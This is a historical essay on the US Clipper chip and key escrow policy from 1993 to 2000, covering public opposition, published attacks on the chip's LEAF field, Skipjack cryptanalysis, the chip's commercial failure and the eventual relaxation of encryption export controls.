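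That is a fair reading of what the agencies believed, but the president had not necessarily accepted their advice. They gave it two months before the White House announced a voluntary program, so Harris and Kammer may well have described the administration's intentions accurately. Those intentions did not bind anyone later, however. Louis Freeh, who followed Sessions as FBI director, said the voluntary policy would have to change if, five years on, the bureau was intercepting only encrypted material it could not read.

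### Polls, petitions and Congress

Opposition to the chip extended beyond specialists. *Doomed to Repeat History?*, a history of the encryption disputes (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), describes a coalition that included leaders from across the political spectrum. *The 700 Club*, a conservative Christian television programme, warned its viewers about the chip in October 1993, according to an index of documents kept by EFF. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a campaigning group, collected 45,000 signatures on an internet petition. This was a lot for 1994, but the signers were self-selected and already online, so they were not typical of Americans as a whole.

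A poll for Time and CNN gives a better idea of general public opinion. Yankelovich Partners questioned 1,000 Americans around the start of March 1994. Two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls was more important than preserving the police's ability to wiretap, and 80% opposed the Clipper chip after interviewers told them about it.

With 1,000 people, random error is only about three percentage points either way, but the wording could matter much more. Most respondents had probably never thought about key escrow, so their answers would depend heavily on how the interviewer described it, and Time did not print the description. An interviewer could truthfully call Clipper a chip that let the government listen to private calls, or a strong scrambler that police could unlock with a court order. These descriptions would probably get different results. The poll suggests that the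 chip was easy to dislike, but 80% is not a reliable measure of settled opinion.

Campaigners used the figure at once. McCandlish (1994), in *80% of even the NONnet public oppose Clipper (…when informed)*, urged EFF's supporters to tell other people about the chip and to write in favour of Representative Maria Cantwell's bill to loosen export rules for other encryption. Representative George Brown introduced a bill that would have let people sue the government if an official wilfully released their keys without authority, but Congress adjourned before it advanced. In July, Vice President Al Gore described the administration's current thinking on the chip in a letter. Senator Patrick Leahy (1994), in *Statement of Patrick Leahy on Vice President Gore's Clipper Chip Letter*, wrote that the letter represented "no change in policy" because the administration still stood behind Clipper as the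 federal standard for telephone communications.

### Approval

By the time of the poll, the commerce secretary had already approved the standard. The government announced the approval on 4 February 1994. In *Statement of the Vice President*, issued that day, Gore (1994) called encryption "a law and order issue".

Kammer admitted in NIST's announcement that "the vast majority of comments were negative". He said many reflected misunderstanding or scepticism about the promise that the standard would be voluntary. NIST could correct misunderstandings by explaining the policy again, but the sceptics already understood the promise and did not believe it. The standard took effect on 11 March.

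## Technical weaknesses found from 1994 onwards

In April 1994, a month after the standard took effect, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories wrote a paper showing how to use the government's cipher without giving the government access. The NSA had supplied the equipment. Some of its staff had visited Bell Labs to answer questions about key escrow, and they agreed when Blaze and a colleague, Steve Bellovin, asked half-jokingly whether they could post a summary online. A week after the summary appeared, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters and gave him prototypes of Tessera, a plug-in card with a Capstone chip. Blaze recalls that the agency asked only that he try the card and perhaps find interesting uses for it, and that it agreed to let him publish the results.

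Most questions about key escrow at the time were either political or impossible to answer without classified information. Blaze chose to examine what forces a user to send a valid LEAF, which he could test with a card and a computer.

### Guessing an acceptable LEAF

A chip would not decrypt until it had received a LEAF that passed its check. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, Blaze (1994) first tried some obvious ways around this. The card rejected every version of a valid LEAF in which he had changed a single bit, a LEAF from an earlier session key, and one sent with the wrong initialization vector. The checksum therefore had to depend on the session key, the initialization vector and the rest of the LEAF. A user could not copy the checksum from a valid LEAF into a false one, because the chip had encrypted the whole LEAF with the family key, which users did not have.

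But the receiving chip could check only the checksum, which had 16 bits and therefore just 65,536 possible values. If a user presents a random 128-bit block as a LEAF, the chip decrypts it with the family key and finds a random number where the checksum should be. On average, that number will be correct once in 65,536 tries. The user's own card runs the same check, so the user can try random blocks on it until it accepts one, and then send only that block with the message.

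Blaze's card took about 38 milliseconds per guess, so a search averaging 65,536 guesses takes about 42 minutes. Splitting the work among 60 cards would cut this to less than 45 seconds.

An investigator who decrypted the false LEAF would find a correct checksum, a random serial number and 80 random bits in place of the encrypted session key. The serial number would almost certainly not belong to any chip, since there were 4.3 billion possible numbers and only about 17,000 chips with keys in escrow that spring. The investigator might well realise that the LEAF was forged, but still could not read the message.

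Blaze used the method in a program for storing encrypted files. The search added 30 to 50 minutes, but it ran in the background, and the program otherwise worked just like a version that followed the rules. The search would delay e-mail, although someone with few correspondents might be able to prepare session keys and false LEAFs in advance. The method was much harder to use for telephone calls, because the search can't start until the two telephones agree on a new session key at the beginning of the call.

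Two people who both wanted to avoid escrow didn't need to search for a valid LEAF, because each could generate one on their own card and feed it back to that card without sending any LEAF to the other person.

Ken Shirriff had already suggested in an online discussion in January 1994 that guessing might defeat the checksum, and Blaze credits him in his paper. Blaze showed that guessing worked on a real card and measured how long it took.

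### NIST's reply

Blaze sent the paper to his contacts at the NSA, who took it well. In May somebody passed a copy to the New York Times, which put the story on its front page. Some AT&T executives could not understand why a company researcher would publish such a paper, but Bell Labs managers supported him.

NIST replied on 2 June in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It pointed out that Blaze's methods affected only law enforcement access and, as Blaze himself had written, did not help anyone read users' messages or tamper with signed ones. NIST also quoted his remark that 28 minutes was too long to wait for a secure telephone call. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid a wiretap would probably do something simpler, such as buying a device without escrow or encrypting the message a second time with another device. Government researchers had known that a user could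 defeat the access feature with "substantial time and trouble", and had accepted this as one of the trade-offs in any design. NIST maintained that key escrow had met its basic objective and was still the only technology that combined very secure communications with lawful wiretaps. It also argued that most Americans had almost no privacy on their telephones and that the voluntary system would give them some.

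The figure of 28 minutes came from Blaze's draft of 20 May. Bellovin explained the calculation in a mailing-list message, *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (smb, 1994), as 32,768 guesses at about 50 milliseconds each. (This comes to just over 27 minutes, so he had presumably rounded the 50.) The family key hides the checksums, so the user can only guess at random, and many guesses repeat a checksum that has already failed. The average is therefore 65,536 guesses; half that number would be right only if the user could try each possible checksum once. Blaze's August version used 65,536 guesses and the faster time of 38 milliseconds, which give 42 minutes.

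NIST was right that a false LEAF did not harm users' secrecy. It even made a message safer for its sender, because nobody could use an escrowed key to decrypt it. NIST was also right about telephones, at least for someone with a single card, and the owner of an AT&T telephone could not feed guesses to the chip anyway. But NIST's reply did not address the use of false LEAFs for e-mail, faxes or stored files, where a delay matters much less. The NSA had developed Capstone and its card for these uses. The reply also did not address the possibility of sharing the search among several cards.

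The argument about simpler methods is weaker. Such methods existed, but critics of the chip had been saying so for a year. These methods also required the other person's cooperation, whereas a false LEAF worked with anyone who had an ordinary card, without that person noticing anything unusual. Denning and Smid had worried most about devices that could work this way.

Blaze expected that once a programmer had written the software, other people could download and use it with little or no skill.

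NIST later issued a technical fact sheet, which the internet newsletter RISKS Digest (1994) printed on 17 June. According to the fact sheet, the chip's designers had fully understood this kind of attack. Companies they consulted had at first opposed any checksum, because a single transmission error could then invalidate the LEAF and stop the call. The companies eventually accepted one if the LEAF was no longer than 128 bits, which left only 16 bits for the checksum. NIST considered 16 bits enough for telephones.

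The fact sheet also said that the NSA had already added safeguards against such attacks to the production version of the Tessera card, but it did not describe them. So the NSA apparently thought the attack was worth preventing on computers, even though NIST had called it "very unlikely" that anyone would use such methods in practice. Blaze had told readers in *Paper available via ftp* (Blaze, 1994), a message of 6 June, that the production card would differ in some respects from his prototype.

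### What a repair would have cost

The obvious repair was a longer checksum, since each extra bit doubles the search. At Blaze's speed of 38 milliseconds per guess, the average times would be:

| Length of checksum | One card | 60 cards |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (the actual design) | 42 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 23 bits (the April 1993 plan) | 3.7 days | 89 minutes |
| 32 bits | 5.2 years | 1 month |
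| 64 bits | 22 billion years | 370 million years |

A 32-bit checksum would have stopped almost everyone from guessing a valid value, although Blaze thought that using the chip more directly might make guessing much faster than going through a card. But the LEAF had no room for a longer checksum, and lengthening it would have meant redesigning chips, communication protocols and the programs that used them. Shortening the serial number to make room would not have worked either, because the designers had already found 25 bits too few.

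Blaze and Bellovin worked out a way to make room for a longer checksum by shortening the encrypted session key. The LEAF would contain only 64 of the key's 80 bits, freeing 16 for the checksum. An investigator would then have to find the missing bits by trying up to 65,536 possibilities. This would be easy because the investigator, unlike someone forging a LEAF, could use fast, specially built hardware and would not have to wait for a card to respond. Blaze estimated that the search would add at most a few seconds to decryption. This was the least disruptive of the repairs, though it still required changing the chips.

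Slowing down the check would have been less effective. If a chip took two seconds to check each LEAF, the average search on one card would take about 36 hours instead of 42 minutes. Someone with 60 cards could cut this to about 36 minutes, while every honest caller would wait longer for a connection.

A chip could instead count invalid LEAFs and shut itself down after too many. This would stop the guessing, but an outsider could then disable someone else's telephone by injecting noise into the line to damage the LEAFs. A long delay after each failure would create a similar problem. Police and ambulance services probably could not rely on such a telephone.

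Finally, the government could have sold the cards only to people it trusted. Blaze doubted this would work, and it would have defeated the purpose of a program meant to make strong encryption widely available.

Of these repairs, only the restriction on sales could also have stopped two cooperating users. Designers could instead make a chip reject any LEAF that it had generated itself, but then an honest user could not easily encrypt a file and decrypt it later on the same card. Users could also get around the rule by buying a second card.

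Blaze traced these difficulties to an unusual feature of key escrow. In an ordinary secure call, both parties want to know if someone tampers with the key exchange. But the LEAF serves only a wiretapper, who takes no active part in the exchange and cannot reject an invalid LEAF. The chip has to require a valid LEAF on the wiretapper's behalf, against its own owner, who controls its inputs and can experiment on it in private. Once the chips are in use, the wiretapper can do little more to enforce this requirement. Blaze cited pirate cable-television decoders and copy-protected software as evidence that people quickly find ways around controls on widely sold products. He was not sure that anyone could build an escrow system that was both generally useful and impossible to evade.

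### Using someone else's LEAF

In 1995 Frankel and Yung found weaknesses that a longer checksum would not have fixed. *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited* describes how they attached the LEAF from one Clipper chip to a message encrypted by another. They tested this on real chips at GTE Laboratories.

Suppose the executive sends a message to a supplier who is a criminal. The supplier's equipment now has the session key and the executive's LEAF. The supplier uses the same session key for a message to an accomplice, and attaches the executive's LEAF instead of a new one. The accomplice's chip accepts it, because the checksum is correct for that key and initialization vector. Investigators tapping the supplier find the executive's serial number and ask the escrow agents for the executive's unit key. With it they can read the criminal message, because the LEAF contains the right session key, but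 they can also decrypt the executive's own calls.

Frankel and Yung could use the borrowed LEAF only with its original initialization vector, but a Clipper chip generated a new vector every time it encrypted something. When decrypting, however, the chip accepted a vector from outside. It used the session key and this vector to generate a stream of bits, which it combined with the data by exclusive-or. Frankel and Yung therefore had the chip decrypt a message of all zeros. Exclusive-or with zeros changes nothing, so the output was the stream itself, which they could combine with their own message outside the chip.

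The attack is harder if both parties contribute to every new session key, as they did on AT&T's telephones, because a criminal cannot make an honest person's equipment reuse an old key and needs an accomplice at the other end. The attack also requires access to the keys and LEAFs outside the sealed hardware. It was therefore a greater danger to computer networks than to telephones.

Frankel and Yung thought courts should know that a LEAF did not prove which chip had encrypted a message. Investigators might suspect an innocent person whose LEAF someone else had used. A defendant might also use the LEAF as a false alibi, by arguing that the chip that apparently sent the message was somewhere else at the time.

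Their other attack improved on Blaze's method for two cooperating users, which investigators could detect because the LEAFs were missing. In theirs, the two users calculate a second key from their session key. Each user's chip makes a LEAF containing the second key, and the users send these LEAFs in place of the real ones. Before decrypting, each user swaps the LEAF that arrived for a valid one generated on their own chip. Investigators would see genuine serial numbers and correct checksums, and the escrow agents would release the right unit keys. But decrypting the message with the key inside the LEAF would produce only noise. The attack required no searching, so it could work during a live call, and shutting down chips after failed guesses would not prevent it.

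Designers could have stopped people from borrowing LEAFs by making each chip calculate the session key partly from the sender's and receiver's identities. To stop the two cooperating users, chips would also have had to verify the origin of every message, which would have required far more processing. Frankel and Yung also noticed a problem with the government's marketing plan. If the chips became cheap, criminals could buy many and keep switching between them, so investigators would need one unit key after another to follow the conversation.

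### The strength of Skipjack

None of these attacks broke the Skipjack cipher itself. Brickell and four other outside experts had examined it for the government in the summer of 1993. One of them, David Maher, was working on AT&T's Clipper telephone at the time. The group found no significant risk that anyone would discover a faster way to break Skipjack than trying every key. They also calculated that, if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would be 36 years before trying every Skipjack key cost as little as breaking DES did in 1993.

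The experts had little more than a month, and they said that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of work. They concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher, and ran some tests of their own with help from its staff. They left the rest of the escrow system, parts of which were still being designed, for a later report, so their favourable verdict did not cover the LEAF.

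Other cryptographers had to wait until June 1998, when the NSA declassified Skipjack. The Department of Defense's *Encryption Formulas Declassified* (1998) said this would let companies make software and smart cards compatible with Fortezza, the new name for Tessera. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1998) gave a less flattering explanation. He wrote that the Defense Department's e-mail system worked only with Fortezza's ciphers, but the NSA could not install cards and readers fast enough. It had to either turn off encryption or put Skipjack into software, where there was little point in keeping it classified. Schneier cited no documents, but his account fits the official statement well. Declassification also let anyone use Skipjack without escrow, which the government had tried to prevent in 1993 by insisting on hardware.

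The first entry in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) is dated 25 June, a day after the cipher's description appeared online. By 2 July the group had broken a version with only three of the cipher's 320 exclusive-or operations removed. A personal computer could carry out that attack in a few seconds.

Skipjack scrambles data in 32 rounds, and cryptographers often test a cipher by attacking a version with fewer. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on a 31-round version, first presented in 1999. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. After 24 rounds, certain differences between the two results can never occur, so the attacker can eliminate any key that would imply one of them.

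With 31 rounds, the attack takes about 2⁷⁸ steps, only four times fewer than the 2⁸⁰ needed to try every key. It also requires about two billion gigabytes of memory and the encryption of at least 17 billion messages of the attacker's choosing. With all 32 rounds, trying every key is quicker, because each pair of messages eliminates too few keys to justify the work of analysing it. One round is a narrow margin, but the attack was impractical even against 31 rounds, and the result supports what the experts concluded in 1993.

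Schneier judged Skipjack's design sound but "very fragile", because almost any change to it produced a breakable cipher. He would have considered using Skipjack himself if its key had been longer than 80 bits.

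## How key escrow was abandoned, 1994 to 2000

AT&T was the only company that built a full product around the Clipper chip, and the product found few buyers. By autumn 1995 AT&T had sold about 17,000 telephone security devices of all models, according to *Cryptography in the 1990s*, a chapter of Diffie and Landau's *Privacy on the Line* (2007). The FBI had bought 9,000 of them, all with Clipper chips, to get the market started. Most of the rest were export models with a different cipher, which went to Venezuela and several Middle Eastern countries, leaving fewer than 4,000 for all other buyers. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) gives a lower total of 10,000 to 15,000 devices by early 1996.

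In *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, a photo caption, Blaze writes that most of the devices the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years. AT&T eventually sold the division that made them.

### Why so few people bought it

The device cost more than $1,000, but not mainly because of the escrow chip, which cost $26. The earlier DES model had been expensive too, although Diffie and Landau put its manufacturing cost at only $100 to $200. The government's secure telephone, the STU-III, cost about $1,500, and manufacturers had produced more than 300,000 by the mid-1990s, so people who had to protect secrets would evidently pay that much. Most executives didn't think they had to protect theirs, and an executive who did would also have to persuade the person at the other end of the call to buy a device.

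Clipper made this second problem worse, because a Clipper telephone could not hold an encrypted call with a telephone that had only other ciphers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005) gives this as a reason people had little incentive to buy a Clipper telephone. AT&T responded with a model that had a Clipper chip and two other ciphers, and used whichever cipher the other telephone had. The government had no escrowed key for calls that used the other two ciphers.

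Diffie and Landau think the DES model might have sold as well as AT&T hoped. In their view, the immediate effect of the government's standard was to end the first secure telephone aimed at a mass market, and by 1997 nobody had replaced it. But they acknowledge that people did not rush to encrypt their calls and e-mail after the government lifted most restrictions in 2000, so demand for the DES model might have been modest too.

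Cost mattered much more on computers. The Capstone chip cost about $90, while a software company could add encryption to another copy of a program for almost nothing. Blaze argues that Clipper made something expensive again just as it was becoming inherently cheap. The encryption software that prevailed came mainly with other products, such as web browsers, and worked without the user having to do anything. PGP played a smaller part, and Denning and Schneier both remember it as too hard for ordinary people to use.

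Poor sales alone did not force the government to abandon the Clipper chip. In June 1994 senators asked whether it would do so if nobody outside government used the chip. NIST replied that the standard protected federal information well and should stay in force regardless.

### Gore's letter and the software proposal

The White House was nevertheless looking for something that industry would accept. On 20 July 1994 Vice President Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell, who wanted looser export rules for encryption. Gore (1994) said that Clipper was a standard only for telephones, and promised to work with industry on a cheaper and more versatile form of key escrow for computer and video networks. The new system could run in software, would not need a secret cipher, and would be voluntary and exportable. Private companies could hold the keys, and would be strictly liable if they released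 any without legal authority.

EFF concluded from the letter that Clipper had no future in the digital world, while Senator Leahy saw no change in policy. Both were right, because Gore had given up on putting the chip in computers but not on escrow. Days before the government approved the standard in February, the NSA had tried to extend it to computer cards. The agency dropped the change only after NIST's scientists objected.

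Clipper had needed special hardware to protect its secrets. NIST, Georgetown University and the company Trusted Information Systems worked out a way to do key escrow in software, using public-key cryptography. The sender's software encrypts the session key with a public key belonging to the escrow agent and attaches the result to the message. The agent can decrypt it with the matching private key, which never has to be on the user's computer. But users can alter software much more easily than a chip.

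On 17 August 1995 the administration offered to let companies export escrowed software with keys of up to 64 bits. It then set ten conditions, including that the software could not work with unescrowed versions of itself and that the escrow agents had to be in the United States or in a country that had agreed to guarantee the US government access to the keys. In 1993 the government had offered unusually strong encryption in return for escrow, with Skipjack's 80-bit keys. Now it wanted both escrow and a 64-bit limit, which made keys 65,536 times easier to guess than Skipjack's.

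Companies discussed the plan with officials at a NIST workshop on 15 September. Edwards (1995), in *Friday's NIST Key Escrow FIPS Workshop*, reported that many of them liked the idea of a standard way to recover stored data. But most, with the exception of one man from IBM, saw no need for access to their live communications, which the officials kept asking about. Edwards was not a neutral observer, and wore a T-shirt of the Cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who campaigned for private encryption. Still, the government never issued the software standard that the workshop was meant to begin.

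### Key recovery in exchange for export licences

On 12 July 1996 the White House announced another version of key escrow, which it now preferred to call key recovery. "Trusted private sector parties" would hold the keys. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, told Jarvis and Martin that officials marketed key recovery as something everybody would want, because people lose their keys.

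This is a good argument for keeping spare keys to stored files. If the lawyer from the earlier example encrypts the only copy of a contract and then loses the key, the contract is gone. Police wanted access to telephone calls as well as stored files, but callers have little use for a spare key. If something goes wrong with the key to a call, the lawyer can call again, and neither caller needs the key once the call is over.

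In October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export DES and other products with 56-bit keys, instead of the usual 40 bits, from January 1997 if they promised to build key recovery into later products. Each licence lasted six months, and a company that could not show progress might lose it. After two years, only products with key recovery could be exported with keys longer than 40 bits. In November President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's export controls.

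Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and RSA, formed a Key Recovery Alliance, which grew to more than fifty members. Gore's office called this a critical mass. But membership is weak evidence that a company wanted key recovery, because companies could get a better export licence immediately in return for a promise about the future. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA, wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later told Jarvis and Martin that some members wanted to help, while others just didn't want to say no.

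Outsiders cannot tell how many of these companies made real progress, because their reports to the government were confidential. The permission they received also lost much of its value in July 1998, when EFF broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that cost $250,000. EFF was lucky to find the key after searching a quarter of the possibilities, but an average search would still have taken less than five days. The government dropped the arrangement in autumn 1999.

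### The National Research Council's study

During the Clipper dispute, Congress had asked for an independent review of encryption policy. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, appointed 16 people to conduct it, including a former deputy director of the NSA and a former attorney general. Many opponents of escrow expected such a group to support the administration.

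The National Research Council concluded in 1996 that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Encryption could hide crimes from the police, but it could also prevent crimes, such as the theft of trade secrets, and protect banks, power grids and telephone networks. The panel also thought that encryption would inevitably spread in the long run. Export controls could slow the sale of products but could not stop knowledge from crossing borders, so the government could influence only how encryption spread.

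The panel recommended that no law should bar Americans from making, selling or using any kind of encryption, and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. It advised caution on escrow because nobody had run such a system on a large scale and new technologies tend to have flaws. It said the government should explore escrow for its own uses before promoting it to anyone else. The panel disagreed with the opponents on some points. It wanted to relax export controls but not abolish them, suggested that Congress consider making it a crime to use encryption with criminal intent, and urged more help for police in adapting to new technology.

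Thirteen of the panel's members had security clearances, and they concluded that people could debate the policy reasonably without classified information, though intelligence officials had long maintained the opposite. Outsiders could not check this conclusion, but a panel with so many former national security officials had no obvious reason to understate the importance of the classified information.

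### *The Risks of Key Recovery*

A year later, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Diffie, Blaze and Schneier, examined what key recovery would require in practice. *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997) considered only the technical problems, not whether governments ought to have access. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaigning group with industry funding, coordinated the work.

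Their argument starts from governments' demand for access to nearly all encrypted communications and files within two hours, at any time of day, without the owner's knowledge. If a detective in a small town asks for a key at three in the morning, the company holding it has to confirm the detective's identity, check that the court order is genuine and covers the right person and dates, find the key, send it securely and record what it has done. The United States had more than 17,000 law enforcement agencies that might make such requests. An impostor could exploit the hurry, and one who had stolen an officer's digital signature key could forge repeated requests. The key's owner would be most likely to notice a mistake, but the company could not tell the owner about the request.

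The Clipper procedure, in which officers carried disks to the wiretap, was much slower and more careful. It might work for a few wiretaps a week, but it could not work for the worldwide system that Abelson and colleagues thought governments might need by 2000, with thousands of products, perhaps 100 million internet users and hundreds of billions of session keys.

The group also argued that stores of keys would attract thieves and corrupt insiders, since one theft could expose a whole company's data. Splitting each key between two agents would reduce this risk but at least double the agents' costs, and somebody would still have to reassemble the key. Telephones would also lose a useful protection, because a device without key recovery can destroy its session key after a call so that nobody can ever decrypt a recording of it. Key recovery requires somebody to keep the means of decrypting the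 call, and a thief might find it years later.

These arguments rest on general experience with secure systems, since nobody had built key recovery on this scale. The group warned that it could cost many billions of dollars but did not calculate a figure, and it could not say how often keys would leak. It claimed that nobody yet knew how to build and run such a system securely. Clipper supported that claim, since outsiders soon found flaws in its escrow system even though the NSA had designed it.

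### Why foreigners might have bought the chip

In 1994 senators had asked why foreign customers would want an American chip when the US government held the keys. NIST replied that it depended on whom the customer feared. A government with little technical expertise might worry more about its neighbours, terrorists or political opponents than about the United States, and accept American access in exchange for protection from them. NIST did not expect many such customers, but was more hopeful about private ones. A pay-television company, for example, wants to stop people from watching without paying, and probably does not care whether the NSA has access. Other customers might want to talk securely with American businesses that used the chip.

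NIST reasonably expected some foreign buyers to prefer strong encryption with escrow to weak encryption without it, but the few sales figures do not support this. Most of the AT&T devices that the FBI did not buy were export models without escrow, and Blaze heard that their 40-bit cipher was weak even for its key length. So most of the known foreign buyers took weak encryption without escrow. However, they may not have known how weak the cipher was, or had a real choice between it and strong encryption with escrow.

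NIST also told the senators that the government approved more than 95% of applications to export encryption. This figure is a poor measure of the sales that the rules prevented, because companies had no reason to apply for a licence they did not expect to get.

### Forecasts of lost sales

American companies said that foreign customers would buy from foreign suppliers instead, and they could show that such suppliers existed. In June 1993 a trade group, the Software Publishers Association, counted 143 foreign encryption products and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used DES. Senator Patty Murray told NIST that she had downloaded an Austrian DES program in her Senate office, although an American company could not have sold a comparable program abroad.

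The forecasts of lost sales were less certain. In early 1996 the Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group of large American computer makers, predicted that the country would lose $30 billion to $60 billion in revenue and more than 200,000 jobs by 2000 because of export controls. Its members wanted the controls lifted, and the forecast depended on guesses about how much foreigners would care about encryption when choosing computers and software.

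In 1998 an advisory committee to the president provided better evidence. It found that many business customers would not buy software without encryption, and that American companies were asking foreign partners to add strong encryption to their products. German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli firms had all benefited. But this harm came from export controls in general. So few escrowed products were on sale that the committee could not have measured how many foreigners would refuse them.

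### Lotus Notes in Sweden

Lotus Notes, an American program for e-mail and shared documents, shows how some foreign users reacted to a similar arrangement. In January 1996 Lotus announced that the export version would use 64-bit keys but would send 24 bits of each key with the message, encrypted so that the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to guess only the other 40 bits, which was nearly 17 million times easier than guessing all 64, as everyone else had to. This let Lotus give its customers better protection against ordinary criminals while staying within the 40-bit limit as far as the NSA was concerned.

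In November 1997 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Swedish members of parliament and tax officials were using this version. Officials told the paper that they had not known about the NSA's share of the keys and were unhappy about it. Lotus had announced the arrangement almost two years earlier, but the news had evidently not reached these users. The case supports the companies' claim that foreign governments would object to American access. It also shows that a product with such access could sell abroad, at least while buyers did not know about it.

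### Foreign governments and the OECD

The administration needed other governments to join in, because escrow would be little use if people could buy unescrowed products from other countries. After failing to reach agreements with individual governments, it turned to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 29 mostly rich democracies, which took up the issue of encryption in early 1996.

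The American delegation to the OECD was unusual for an economic organisation. A computer crime specialist from the Justice Department usually led it, and Stewart Baker, formerly of the NSA, took part. Another Justice Department official went to work at the OECD and drafted the policy. The Japanese delegates asked what would stop criminals from using their own encryption, much as Americans had in 1993. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed escrow on civil liberties grounds. German companies were selling strong encryption that their American competitors could not export, and the German government had little interest in stopping them.

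France and Britain were the main supporters of the American position. France had long restricted the use of encryption, and a law of July 1996 let people use strong encryption without individual permission if they left their keys with approved agents. France gave up this plan in January 1999. In Britain, the Department of Trade and Industry had sponsored research on escrow soon after the Clipper announcement, and Diffie and Landau write that officials were also preparing a law that would in effect ban unescrowed encryption. The Labour government that took office in 1997 was less willing to back the American position.

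The OECD published its guidelines in March 1997. They said that markets should determine how encryption developed, and did not endorse key escrow. Marc Rotenberg of EPIC later called this an explicit rejection, but Diffie and Landau seem more accurate in saying that the guidelines "sidestepped" the subject. The European Commission criticized escrow more directly in October, pointing out that people could easily get around it, that involving a third party made leaks more likely, and that escrow would be difficult to run across borders. The Commission added that people who feared monitoring might prefer to stay offline.

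### Congress and the end of the export limits

Members of Congress introduced bills on both sides, and for years none of them passed. These were the main ones:

| Bill | Main provisions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted Communications Privacy Act (Leahy, 1996) | Looser export rules, freedom to use any encryption at home, legal duties for escrow agents | Did not pass |
| PRO-CODE (Burns, 1996 and 1997) | Looser export rules, no compulsory escrow | A Senate committee set it aside for the next bill |
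| Secure Public Networks Act (Kerrey and McCain, 1997) | Tighter export rules, incentives to adopt escrow | Did not pass |
| SAFE (Goodlatte, 1997 and 1999) | Looser export rules, no compulsory escrow, penalties for using encryption in a crime | See below |

In 1997 FBI director Louis Freeh asked Congress to restrict encryption within the United States, even though the administration kept promising not to. One House committee then rewrote SAFE, a bill meant to protect encryption, to impose roughly the controls he wanted. Congress never passed the rewritten bill, but the people who told NIST in 1993 that a voluntary standard might lead to a compulsory one had been right about the FBI.

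By 1999 the administration was under pressure from several sides to relax its export controls on encryption. A report to the European Parliament described ECHELON, a network that the United States and its allies used to intercept satellite communications. European governments responded by relaxing their encryption rules, which made it harder for the United States to keep its controls. The American armed forces wanted to save money by buying commercial software, but many companies left out strong security because of the export rules, instead of making separate versions for home and abroad. Then a new SAFE bill passed all five House committees that had to consider it.

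Before the full House could vote, the White House announced on 16 September 1999 that it would make similar changes itself. Diffie and Landau regard this as a way to keep control of the rules, since a president can rewrite a regulation more easily than a law. Under the new regulations, which appeared on 14 January 2000, key length was no longer a major factor in whether a company could export a product. Officials looked instead at whether the customer was a foreign government and whether the product was standard or adapted for a particular buyer. Since Clipper failed to sell, the government had promoted escrow mainly through export permission, which companies could now get without escrow.

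### Explanations of the failure

The Clipper chip had failed commercially by 1995, but the wider policy of key escrow lasted another two to four years. When people explain "why Clipper failed", some mean the chip and others mean the policy.

Kehl and colleagues call Blaze's discovery of the false LEAFs the "final death blow" to the chip. The timing of Gore's letter to Cantwell, within two months of the New York Times story, fits that account, but he mentioned industry's concerns and the need for a cheaper, more versatile system, not the flaw. Blaze claims only that his paper may have hastened the end. He thinks a sounder chip would also have failed, because its database of keys would have been an attractive target and because software was making special hardware unnecessary. The second reason is persuasive for computers, but weak demand probably mattered more than either reason for telephones.

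To find out why the government gave up on escrow as a whole, Jarvis and Martin approached 55 people and interviewed 11, including former officials, campaigners and industry lobbyists. Most interviewees gave the most weight to industry's warning that escrow would shut American companies out of foreign markets. McConnell called industry "the biggest factor". William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, named several causes but said everyone understood that escrow could not work if companies didn't want it to. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, instead credited court rulings and public anger about privacy.

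Eleven people's memories of events more than twenty years earlier are not conclusive evidence. The interviewers also named industry, private cryptographers and the courts in their questions, which may have influenced the answers. But McConnell and Reinsch were in a good position to know, and neither had an obvious reason to give too much credit to the companies that had defeated their policy.

The interviewees gave less weight to the spread of cryptographic knowledge. Baker recalled that the NSA expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit, and worried much more about large companies. Still, good foreign products existed because that knowledge had spread, and their availability made industry's warning believable.

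The court cases probably had more effect on export rules than on escrow. McConnell said they never came up in briefings on escrow policy. In 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that the First Amendment protected Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, while a judge in Washington dismissed a similar case. An appeals court later agreed with Bernstein, but the new export regulations allowed the government to have the case declared moot before a larger panel of judges could rule.

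Jarvis and Martin also play down Congress, but they treat escrow as largely finished by late 1997. Congress mattered more in 1999, when the SAFE bill was about to reach the House floor. Pressure from Congress was not really separate from pressure from industry, since software companies had lobbied hard for such bills. Foreign refusal was also tied to industry's fears. The companies had predicted it, and in 1997 the OECD and the European Commission issued official statements the companies could cite.

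The FBI's case was also weaker than it had seemed in 1993. Denning told Jarvis and Martin that the bureau had not been having much trouble with encryption. Even in 2010, according to Blaze, investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 wiretaps, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. These figures exclude any wiretaps that investigators did not attempt because they expected encryption. But if encryption had been regularly defeating wiretaps in the 1990s, the administration would have had a stronger answer to the companies.

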